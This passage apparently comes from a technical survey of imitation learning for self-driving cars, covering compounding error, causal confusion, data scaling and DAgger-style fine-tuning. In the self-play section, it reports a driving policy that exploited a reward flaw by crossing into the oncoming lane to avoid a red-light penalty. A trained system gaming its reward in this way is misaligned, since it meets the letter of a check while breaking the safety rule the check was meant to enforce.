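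An experiment in Geiger's slides supports the idea that unfamiliar traffic causes much of the harm. It compares cloned policies on CARLA's older benchmark, in which a collision doesn't necessarily end the drive. A policy trained without traffic succeeded on 96% of navigation tasks on empty roads and 40% with traffic. A policy trained with traffic succeeded on 78% in both conditions, so traffic didn't lower its success rate. But on empty roads it did worse than the first policy, completing only 64% of straight routes, compared with 99%. One possible reason is that it had learned to stop from examples in traffic and sometimes stopped when there was none.

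Stop-and-go driving adds more of the examples that produce inertia, and more recorded paths that reveal when a red light is about to change. In *Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Driving Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that for a car waiting in a queue, such a path runs through the current position of the car in front. They replaced these paths with ones that slow down before colliding with that car. Longer queues should produce more of these examples, but these studies did not measure how their number changes with density.

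Copying the previous action could also cause more errors when the driver has to change speed often, though the residual-prediction experiments by Chuang and colleagues gave only mixed support for this.

Other road users' reactions can increase or reduce the apparent effect of density. Log replay produces false collisions that human drivers would often prevent by braking or moving aside. These should become more common as gaps get smaller, so replay probably exaggerates the effect of density. Yildirim and Fallah (2023), in *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic*, note that some collisions were unavoidable in their tests on recorded German highway traffic. Log replay may also have contributed to the steep rise in collisions with frequent replanning at the dense Frankfurt intersection. However, if nearby vehicles are driven by learned policies with the same weaknesses, their reactions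 can spread an error instead of correcting for it.

### Later policies

Cloned policies have improved on NoCrash, though mostly because they drive better in general. Learning Situational Driving (LSD) combines several cloned policies and learns how much weight to give each in a given situation. Geiger reports that in the new town it succeeded on 93% of drives on empty roads, 66% in regular traffic and 27% in dense traffic, compared with 66%, 49% and 23% for CILRS. Further training with a reward in the simulator raised LSD's success rate in dense traffic to 30%, compared with 41% for the expert.

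The failure rates suggest that LSD didn't reduce the effect of traffic. On empty roads, its rate was 0.07, compared with 0.42 for CILRS. Dense traffic added 1.24 to LSD's rate and 1.05 to CILRS's, which removed most of LSD's advantage. LSD's larger increase may be partly because it drove for longer before failing and so met more traffic.

The combination did help with the trade-off between empty roads and traffic on the older CARLA benchmark. Three policies trained together on data with traffic succeeded on 98% of navigation tasks without traffic and 92% with it, while the single policy succeeded on 78% of both. This suggests that one network had trouble learning when to use each behaviour, and that some of the apparent effect of traffic density came from the policy's design. But the older benchmark has only light traffic and penalises collisions less.

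By 2025, Nguyen and colleagues' student policy drove well on short routes in CARLA, but its driving score can't be compared with a NoCrash success rate. The experiment also didn't repeat the same routes at several traffic densities, so we can't tell from it how much of the density effect remains.

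## What more human driving data does and does not repair

A cloned policy predicts human driving better as its training set grows, at least into the thousands of hours. Its own driving also improves, but in several studies it stopped improving long before the predictions did. Much smaller amounts of targeted data, such as examples of a car returning to its lane, have fixed failures that a huge dataset of ordinary driving did not.

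### Thirty million examples and a parked car

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving policy for Waymo on 30 million examples of human driving, or about 60 days of it. Their data section gives the count as 26 million, which matches 60 days at five examples a second. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the other road users, and predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. Separate systems handled perception and steering, so the network only had to plan the path. Even with this much data, plain cloning produced a policy that got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it, even when there was room to pass.

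The drawing also showed the car's positions over the past eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues realised that a network could learn from these positions to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. It would then never stop when it drove itself. They therefore erased the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current one.

ChauffeurNet uses altered recordings of human driving to teach its policy to recover from errors. The midpoint of a recorded stretch was moved by up to half a metre in each direction, the car was turned there by up to 60 degrees, and a smooth path was fitted through the new point and back to the original path. Paths that curved too sharply were discarded, but those that ran off the road or through another vehicle were kept. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

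A path through another vehicle is a bad thing to imitate, so they added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing in pixels, $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car covers a given pixel at step $k$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user covers it and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty applies to leaving the road. On ordinary recordings the collision penalty soon stops teaching anything, because human drivers don't collide and a network that predicts them well has almost no overlap to correct. The altered drives supply the missing collisions. In the final version, the network also ignored the human's path in a random half of the examples and learned only from the penalties and some related prediction tasks.

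All versions handled stop signs, red lights and lane following. The table shows two harder tests, each with 20 simulated drives.

| Version | Recovers from a position off the lane centre | Hits a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, past motion hidden half the time | Never | About half the time |
| With altered drives | In the slower half of the drives | About half the time |
| With altered drives and penalties | In the slower half of the drives | About half the time |
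| The same, with imitation weighted half as much | Always | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation switched off at random instead | Always | 10% |

Altered drives taught the policy some recovery from drift but did not help it handle the parked car. Pomerleau's shifted images had the same limit. In a third test, with a slow car ahead, the final version twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The version with half-weighted imitation did better.

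The differences between versions are large, but 10% is only two drives out of 20, and the parked-car drives came from four locations. Every version hid past motion half the time, so the tests don't show how much that step helped. Because the tests used a single dataset, they establish that 60 days of driving was too little for this network, but not whether 600 days would also have been too little.

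### Why ordinary driving contains few recoveries

Suppose a driver's distance from the lane centre follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. nuPlan's 1,282 hours of driving, sampled ten times a second, would give about 46 million samples. The car would be more than 80 centimetres off centre in about 2,900 of them, more than a metre off in 26, and probably never more than 1.2 metres off. Collecting 26 samples beyond 1.2 metres would take about 290 times as much driving. More data of the same kind therefore mostly repeats what the dataset already covers, and extends its range very slowly.

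Real drivers get distracted, so large deviations are more common than this. But a human who is a metre off centre is often there on purpose, for instance to pass a cyclist, so the recording shows the driver staying out rather than returning. Useful examples of braking are scarce too. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) attributes a cloned planner's failure behind a slowing car to a lack of training examples from the critical moments before a stop.

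In the earlier bounds, more ordinary driving data reduces $\epsilon$, the error rate in situations the expert meets, but has little effect on $C$, the ratio of how much more often the policy gets into unusual situations than the expert does. Altered drives target $C$ directly. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, describes such recovery data as a standard remedy for compounding errors.

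### Accurate predictions without any view of traffic

ChauffeurNet's plain clone predicted 10,000 held-out examples more accurately than the final version, which drove far better. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found the same inverse relationship between prediction accuracy and driving quality across a range of planners on nuPlan. Their small network, PDM-Open, predicts eight seconds of driving from the car's own motion and, in some versions, the centre line of the lane. It receives no information about other road users. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 possible paths with the car-following formula IDM, simulates each for four seconds and picks the best.

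| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, log replay | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, current motion only | 69 | 50 | 51 |
| PDM-Open, current and past motion | 72 | 34 | 38 |
| PDM-Open, current motion and centre line | 85 | 53 | 54 |
| PDM-Open, all three inputs | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open with all its inputs had the best open-loop score of any planner in the study, so predicting a human's path accurately evidently doesn't require attention to traffic. Adding two seconds of past motion slightly improved the predictions but lowered the driving score in log replay, by 16 points without the centre line and by 3 points with it. In one example, PDM-Open was already extending its own errors half a second into the simulation, and it eventually left the road.

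Part of the mismatch comes from the open-loop score, which penalises an IDM car for picking a different lane from the human. Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, where the other cars use the same formula. That advantage can't explain much here, since IDM scored almost the same in log replay.

A hybrid of the two planners gives more direct evidence. A learned network adjusts PDM-Closed's path to look more like a human's, but only beyond the first two seconds, a part the simulator's controller never uses. The hybrid scored 84 in open loop and 92 for driving in reactive traffic. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the driving score fell to 58. The drop may come partly from accumulating errors and partly from the network overriding PDM-Closed's manoeuvres to avoid other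 cars.

### When recovery examples help

A policy that mostly extends its own motion may not benefit from recovery examples at all. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained versions of one network on up to a million nuPlan frames, varying what the network received about the car's own motion and how the examples were altered. The researchers shifted the car's starting position at random, and in some versions also redrew the scene around the new position to match what the policy would receive after drifting. In others, they replaced the human's future path with a computed path that smoothly rejoined it. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 in log replay.

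| Own motion given to the policy | No changes | Shifted start | Shifted start, scene redrawn | All changes, with computed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| Speed and acceleration | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Speed, acceleration and steering, often hidden in training | 77.3 | 77.7 | 86.5 | 83.0 |
| Past two seconds | 65.8 | – | – | 65.1 |

Recovery examples added 14 points for the policy with no information about its own motion, but none for the policy with two seconds of history. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the second policy's main problem was causal confusion, which these examples don't address. The result suggests that the two failures need separate repairs, and that reliance on past motion can stop the repair for drift from working. Redrawing the scene also mattered, because a shifted example is of little use if it looks different from what the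 policy receives when the car is off centre.

Withholding past information from the policy did not fully solve the problem. In one left turn, increasing only the steering angle given to the policy, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, made it plan a path off the road. Randomly hiding speed, acceleration and steering during training made the policy less sensitive to them and kept its open-loop score at 87. The policy with no motion inputs, which could not tell how fast it was going, scored 81.

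Even a policy that imitated the human perfectly would lose points in nuPlan, because the simulator's controller doesn't follow the planned path exactly. When Cheng and colleagues gave the controller the human's recorded path, the car scored 94.0 on ordinary scenes and 86.0 on hard ones. With exact tracking, it scored 96.6 and 91.6. More human driving data can't teach a policy to correct for these tracking errors, because the controller wasn't used in the recordings.

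### What the scaling curves measure

None of these nuPlan experiments varied the amount of data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did so with training sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest of which covers about 30,000 hours. With $X$ for the number of demonstrations, the average displacement error (scaled by a constant) followed

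$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests on reconstructions of real scenes, the policy's navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to limits of imitation such as causal confusion.

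They conclude that closed-loop driving doesn't follow a power law. The comparison with open-loop error is a little unfair, because the closed-loop score has a maximum and must level off, while the error can keep shrinking towards zero. The two tests also used different scenes, with only 100 in closed loop.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based policies at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They left out past motion so that the policies couldn't rely on it. As the amount of data grew, the error at the end of a three-second path fitted a power law with an exponent of about −0.4, plus a floor at 54% of the largest error they measured. Further improvement takes much more data near that floor. Starting from 8,192 hours, they estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours,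 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. When they tested their fits on larger datasets, the fits tended to predict less error than the policies actually made.

In closed loop, the distance the car drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, or 40 seconds at 90 kilometres per hour. Another 32-fold increase in data made no difference, even though the tests were on highways with very little traffic and the main task was to stay in lane. A larger image network reached the same prediction error with 63% less data, but its driving also stopped improving as data increased.

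Compounding error would produce results like these, and Naumann and colleagues name covariate shift as part of the reason. Another possible explanation is that the policies learned from real camera images but drove in rendered ones. Altering the training images to look more like the simulator's didn't raise the plateau, but it may not have removed the difference. Naumann and colleagues didn't run a test with recovery examples, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

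A Waymo study points the other way. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving to predict the motion of eight road users at once over 11 seconds. The best model size grew with computation $C$ (unrelated to the ratio above) as $C^{0.63}$, and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the computation calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data. Prediction loss fell as a power law, again with a floor.

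For the driving tests, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models to follow a route, then ran them for 30 seconds among road users that were either replayed from recordings or controlled by learned models. Ten times a second, the policy sampled 128 paths and chose one to follow, favouring paths near the middle of the group and those that made more progress. A drive counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training computation grew, following a curve much like the one for prediction loss.

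The Waymo researchers argue that earlier studies found a mismatch because they compared different kinds of model, while the Waymo study changed only the scale. This explains the nuPlan results well but not the NVIDIA plateau, which appeared within a single design. Other differences might explain that plateau. Waymo's models received lists of detected objects rather than rendered images, and choosing a path from the middle of 128 samples probably filters out some odd predictions. Waymo's computation budgets also spanned little more than a factor of 100, and the researchers fitted a failure curve that, too, levels off at a floor. Such a curve looks like steady improvement at first and a plateau later, so the studies may be describing different parts of similar curves.

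The Waymo result also reflects data and model size together, so it can't show what more data would do for a fixed model. Its measure of failure covers progress as well as collisions, which makes it hard to say how much safer the larger models were.

The benefit of more data also depends on the type of model. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that closed-loop success rose with every doubling of the training data. The gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes for planners that output a single path, but continued at the same rate up to the largest dataset for diffusion planners, which can represent several paths. One possible reason is that a single-path network tends to average incompatible choices. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it, and more examples of both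 only make the network's estimate of that average more precise.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a plateau outside driving, in a policy that controls a peg in a simulated table game, with no change of images. As the demonstrations grew from 80,000 steps to 5 million, the share of variance in the expert's actions that the policy predicted rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but the gap in actual play stayed the same. More data can even do harm, as the rise in inertia failures on NoCrash showed. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) lists as one of the puzzles of cloning that smaller datasets sometimes work better.

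### Rare and crowded scenes

The average error mostly reflects uneventful driving. In the NVIDIA dataset, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping, 5.2% was turning and 3% was changing lanes. With 8,192 hours of data, the error at the end of the path was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.54 metres for lane changes. The error for lane changes also fell more slowly as the data grew.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether changing the mix of training data would help more than adding to it. They kept the total at 2 million demonstrations and increased the share of two kinds of scene that the policy handled badly. For the first kind, which apparently involves changing lanes to leave a main road, raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the average displacement error by a third, from 0.788 to 0.529. If the general scaling law held for these scenes, getting the same cut by adding data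 of every kind would take a dataset about eight times as large, or some 14 million extra demonstrations instead of 17,000 of this one kind. For the second kind, joining a highway, going from 643 examples to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter.

More data did help with some unfamiliar scenes. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds of scene from training, including passing an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy predicted these much worse than similar scenes, but with 2 million the gap had nearly closed. The policy could apparently combine high-speed driving and slow passing, which it had learned separately. These results are all open-loop, so they show that the policy predicted human driving more accurately, but not that it crashed less.

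More data seems to help less with the policy's attention to traffic. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) cloned policies from recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them in simulation. Collisions and off-road driving fell as the training set grew, but the improvement levelled off at around 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only 50 hours of driving. They then removed surrounding vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, but the policies did worse. Roelofs and colleagues had found that deleting irrelevant road users changed a network's predictions, and here a similar change affected the driving itself. In both studies, the emptier scenes may simply have been unfamiliar.

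Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read, from the network's internal activity, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Policies trained on more data were better at discounting distant vehicles but still failed to pick out the ones that mattered most for safety. Before near-collisions, the classifiers often could not read the other vehicle's future position from the network's activity until it was too late. When the researchers corrected this internal prediction, the planned path they read from the network usually became safer.

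None of these studies measured how the benefit of more data changes with traffic density. NVIDIA's closed-loop tests had almost no traffic, Jeon and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights, and Waymo chose varied and interesting test scenes but reported a single curve for all of them. The studies also either fixed the length of the drive or ended it at the first failure, so it remains unknown whether more data slows the growth of errors over a drive or only lowers the error rate from the start.

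### Three hours of chosen routes

A policy trained on very little data can drive for a long time if the data covers the task. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) collected demonstrations in three stages. After training on the first, about seven minutes of manual driving, the policy could follow a road but crashed in roughly one drive in ten. The second stage added several hours of broader recordings. For the third, software listed every starting point on two small maps and worked out which turns were possible at the next junction. It then recorded CARLA's autopilot for 30 seconds at a time and kept a recording only after checking which turn the car had actually made, producing 448 recordings, or 3.3 hours.

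The resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, on the training maps and on routes absent from the training data, and it could drive in an unfamiliar town. At 20 decisions a second, a policy makes 72,000 decisions an hour. To have an even chance of driving for an hour without an irreversible mistake, it can make only about one such mistake per 100,000 decisions on average, so this policy must have been correcting most of its small errors. Kieto saw it leave the road and return, although the only off-centre driving in its training data came from starting positions shifted by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees.

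These observations come from unrecorded runs with no other traffic, pedestrians or working traffic lights. The policy also received 25 points along the lane ahead from the simulator's map, which may have helped it return to course, much as target points did for TransFuser. The stages differed in data quantity, variety and driver, so the improvement can't be credited to coverage alone.

Coverage was also harder to control than expected. The recordings were balanced between left turns, right turns and driving straight on, but 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving the junction. The training loss averages over moments rather than manoeuvres, and the error on right turns stayed at about twice the error on straight driving. Kieto proposes training on subsets of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 3.3 hours,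 and scoring how well each policy drives. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the experiment would also need sets of equal length, some with many different routes and others with a few routes driven repeatedly.

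## What training on the policy's own driving repairs

If a cloned policy fails because its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations, training it in those situations should remove the failures. In a simple racing game, this training removed all of them. In more realistic simulators, the reductions range from about a quarter of collisions to nine tenths of incidents per kilometre. The training needs a source of correct actions for situations that no human driver recorded, and poor labels can make a policy worse.

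### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in the same paper as their bounds. It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy drives.
3. The expert labels every situation that the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.

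The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation. Training now reduces errors on the policy's own drives, so the bound grows linearly with $T$ if the expert can recover quickly.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. A human supplied the correct steering. The policy was a linear formula that took an image of 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering value five times a second. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra laps of human driving did not help plain cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

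This is unusually clean evidence for compounding error. The policies shared the same expert and formula and were compared at equal amounts of data, so the difference came from which situations the examples covered. However, the game had a fixed speed and no traffic.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included examples of getting free, and Mario learned to escape. The failure resembles that of a car that stops and never restarts. Latching may have contributed, since the policy's inputs included its last six actions, but Ross and colleagues did not test for it.

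Human labels are much harder to get for real driving. A person would have to judge the right steering angle at every moment while the policy steers, and in a real car the policy's mistakes are dangerous. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) call repeated expert labelling impractical for autonomous driving. Their method used nearly 140 hours of simulated driving, which someone would otherwise have had to label moment by moment.

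### Using the recorded drive as the label

A recording of what the human did next can replace a new label, as long as the policy stays close to the human's path. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called CAT-K ("closest among top K"). The paper's main model simulates traffic by choosing each road user's next half-second movement from 2,048 options.

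During fine-tuning, the model lists its $K$ most likely movements, and the road user makes whichever one ends closest to the recorded position:

$$c_t = \arg\min_{c \,\in\, \text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t, x_c),\, \hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $x_c$ is movement $c$ on the menu, $f$ gives the resulting state, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the recorded next state, and $d$ measures distance. The training label is the movement on the whole menu that ends closest to $\hat s_{t+1}$. With $K=1$ the model follows its own first choice, and with $K=2{,}048$ it stays as close to the recording as the menu allows. Zhang and colleagues mostly used $K=32$.

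The guidance was essential. On a realism scale where higher is better, the cloned model scored 0.758. Guided fine-tuning with $K=32$ raised this to 0.762, but fine-tuning on the model's unguided first choices lowered it to 0.636. Without guidance, the model may drive straight on where the recorded car turned left, and a label that steers it back to the left-turn path then makes no sense. Randomly disturbing the recorded paths didn't help either, probably because the disturbances don't reflect where the model tends to go.

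Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy for a single car, using $K=3$. Over eight-second drives, its collision rate fell from 5.68% to 4.22%, and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Further cloning for the same number of rounds improved neither rate. Across the 880 test scenes, fine-tuning led to about 13 fewer collisions but only about two fewer off-road drives.

RoaD adapts the idea to policies that drive from camera images. Such a policy outputs a whole path, and a controller follows it with some delay and noise, so it is hard to calculate an action that leads exactly back to the human's route. Instead, the policy samples 64 paths, and the car follows the one closest to the human's over the next two seconds. If even that path is more than three metres away on average, the software gradually blends it into the human's. The policy then trains on the resulting drive as a new demonstration.

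Garcia-Cobo and colleagues started with a policy cloned from 20,000 hours of driving and tested it in 920 challenging scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in 3D. Other road users moved as they had in the recordings.

| Further training | Kilometres between incidents | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| More cloning on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
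| Cloning on human drives shown in the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| The policy's own drives, without guidance | 0.48 | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| RoaD | 0.63 | 2.4% | 21.0% |

The third row is the important comparison because it controls for how the simulator's images look. Their appearance explains only a small part of RoaD's gain. The off-road rates are high partly because leaving the marked lanes counts as leaving the road.

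A second cycle of driving and training increased the distance between incidents to 0.66 kilometres, but collisions rose to 4.2%. The tests excluded incidents more than four metres from the human's path, where the images become unreliable. Errors may have compounded most in these cases, so the results don't show how well RoaD handles large deviations.

### Replacing the human with a trained teacher

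Labels taken from a recording get worse as the policy drifts away from it. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) returns to DAgger but uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher practises in a fast simulator that represents the world as map lines and boxes, with no images. The student then drives in AlpaSim. At each situation the student reaches, the software starts the teacher from the same position and uses the path it drives as the label.

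They fine-tuned two camera-based policies, TransFuser and VaVAM. The scene score below is out of 100 and counts progress only in scenes without a failure. The last column is the average distance between TransFuser's three-second predictions and the human's path.

| Further training | TransFuser's scene score | VaVAM's scene score | TransFuser's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 | 4.34 m |
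| Cloning on the same scenes | 12.8 | 25.2 | 0.60 m |
| Own drives, pulled back to the recording as in RoaD | 32.9 | 30.7 | 0.75 m |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 37.1 | 1.67 m |

Cloning made TransFuser's predictions seven times more accurate but halved its driving score, whereas it helped VaVAM. TransFuser receives its own speed and acceleration as inputs, while VaVAM does not receive its speed. This pattern would fit causal confusion, although the two policies differ in many other ways.

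OPTED nearly halved TransFuser's off-road rate, but the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Da Col and colleagues attribute the rise to the car driving further before a scene ends, and the distance between collisions is about the same as before. For this policy, the method apparently repaired drift without making encounters with traffic safer. OPTED did lower VaVAM's collision rate, from 18.6% to 13.5%.

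Some of VaVAM's failures had a different cause. Because it doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, it planned paths that were too slow on highways, and the controller turned the sudden braking into swerves. Limiting combined braking and cornering raised the fine-tuned policy's score from 37.1 to 50.6 without retraining. Withholding speed can prevent a policy from copying its own past motion, but it can also produce plans the car can't follow.

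A separate experiment gave the student the same map and boxes as the teacher. OPTED raised the student's distance between incidents from 0.25 to 2.86 kilometres. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the student reached 3.47 kilometres, but it took 6.2 million simulated drives to come within 5% of the teacher's scene score, compared with 6,800 for OPTED. The original student had copied humans, so part of OPTED's improvement may come from the change of teacher. A clone trained on the teacher's own drives would have separated that effect from the effect of training on the student's own driving.

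### Adding a penalty for crashes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning at Waymo, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

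The first term is the total reward $R$ in the policy's own simulated drives, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second term favours actions that match the human ones in the recordings $\mathcal D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and becomes increasingly negative as the car gets closer. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but only the reward does elsewhere.

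Lu and colleagues graded the test scenes with a classifier trained on about 86,000 labelled examples. It predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss driving the recorded scene in simulation. The table shows the percentage of ten-second drives with a collision or off-road event for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the data. Progress compares the distance the policy drove with the human's, across all scenes.

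| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

In the headline result, BC-SAC had over 38% fewer failures in the hardest group than MGAIL, a relative of GAIL that already trains on its own driving. Compared with plain cloning, BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures. About half of that improvement came with the step from cloning to MGAIL, which adds this training but no explicit penalty for crashing, and the other half came with the step to BC-SAC.

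Across all scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL, even though it covered less distance and so had less chance to fail. But log replay probably made BC-SAC look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy. In 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed car hit the policy's car after the policy's car had departed from the recording.

BC-SAC was also less sensitive to difficulty. Among policies trained on all the data, cloning's failure rate rose from 4.35% across all scenes to 9.74% in the hardest group, while BC-SAC's rose only from 3.35% to 3.72%.

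However, a difficult scene does not necessarily have dense traffic. One pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van can make an almost empty street difficult, while a slow queue of 50 cars may be easy. The hardest scenes may well contain more traffic than average, but the study did not report their traffic density.

### Policies that never copied a human

A policy can also learn entirely from its own driving. In self-play, one policy controls many cars and learns by reinforcement learning in traffic made up of its own copies. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road events, which is 60,000 hours of driving at 50 kilometres per hour. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800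 kilometres in San Francisco. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gigaflow's, because its cars drove among copies of themselves. The result shows that a learned policy can drive stably in traffic for a very long time, but it doesn't compare a cloned policy before and after self-play.

Gigaflow also did well among CARLA's scripted cars, with driving scores of 92 to 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks. CaRL, another reinforcement learning project from 2025, trains policies with a simple reward and a bird's-eye image of the road.

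The drawbacks of this approach are clearest in Sisask and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The network that completed more routes had trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, but it scored only 17 to 29 on the same CARLA benchmarks. It collided about as rarely as Gigaflow, and most of its lost points came from other faults.

Some of those faults came from the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a painted line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. They also gave no reward for halting at stop signs, and the policy usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

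The other 84% of red-light violations came from a mismatch between simulators, as CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Steering and acceleration differ too, and the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly the car responded to commands.

Self-play can also produce habits that people don't share. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car, met oncoming traffic and stopped, and then neither driver gave way. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans, so it adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human data. *TerraZero* (2026) describes an alternative, HR-PPO, which adds an imitation loss to self-play, but this ties the policy to the recorded driving.

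Gigaflow's cars also receive exact information about their surroundings, which on-board sensors can rarely supply, as *Pictura* (2026) points out. Producing camera images for billions of practice steps takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reduces the computation by using simplified images and a form of DAgger in place of reinforcement learning.

### Does causal confusion go too?

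Training on the policy's own driving can break a misleading correlation if the policy's mistakes expose it. In the earlier brake-light example, the light was on for 20 decisions in every 20-second cycle, and the driver braked in 19 of them. Suppose a policy that relies on the light also brakes needlessly for five seconds per cycle, with the light on, and an expert labels all 50 of those decisions "release the brake". The driver or expert then brakes in only 19 of the 70 decisions made with the light on, which is 27% instead of 95%. A policy trained on these examples is much less likely to rely on the light.

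DAgger has been less effective at stopping policies from copying past actions. In the dense-traffic tests described earlier, it helped policies with image history only modestly, and residual prediction did better without any new labels. Those tests don't show what unlimited labelling would achieve.

No amount of practice will stop a policy from relying on a correlation that holds throughout training. If parked cars always line the road in the simulator, a policy that uses them to locate the road is never corrected. Lu and colleagues argue that practice with rewards makes a policy less vulnerable to spurious correlations, but they didn't test this by changing an input.

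DAgger also can't help a policy predict labels that depend on information it lacks. In OPTED's experiments with map-and-box inputs, Da Col and colleagues found that students of the two teachers with memory kept 56% and 66% of their teacher's distance between incidents, compared with 90% for students of the teacher without memory. They argue that a student acting only on the present scene can't reproduce decisions based on the past. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which applies DAgger in CARLA, addresses a similar problem by matching the expert's field of view to the student's.

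### Long drives and dense traffic

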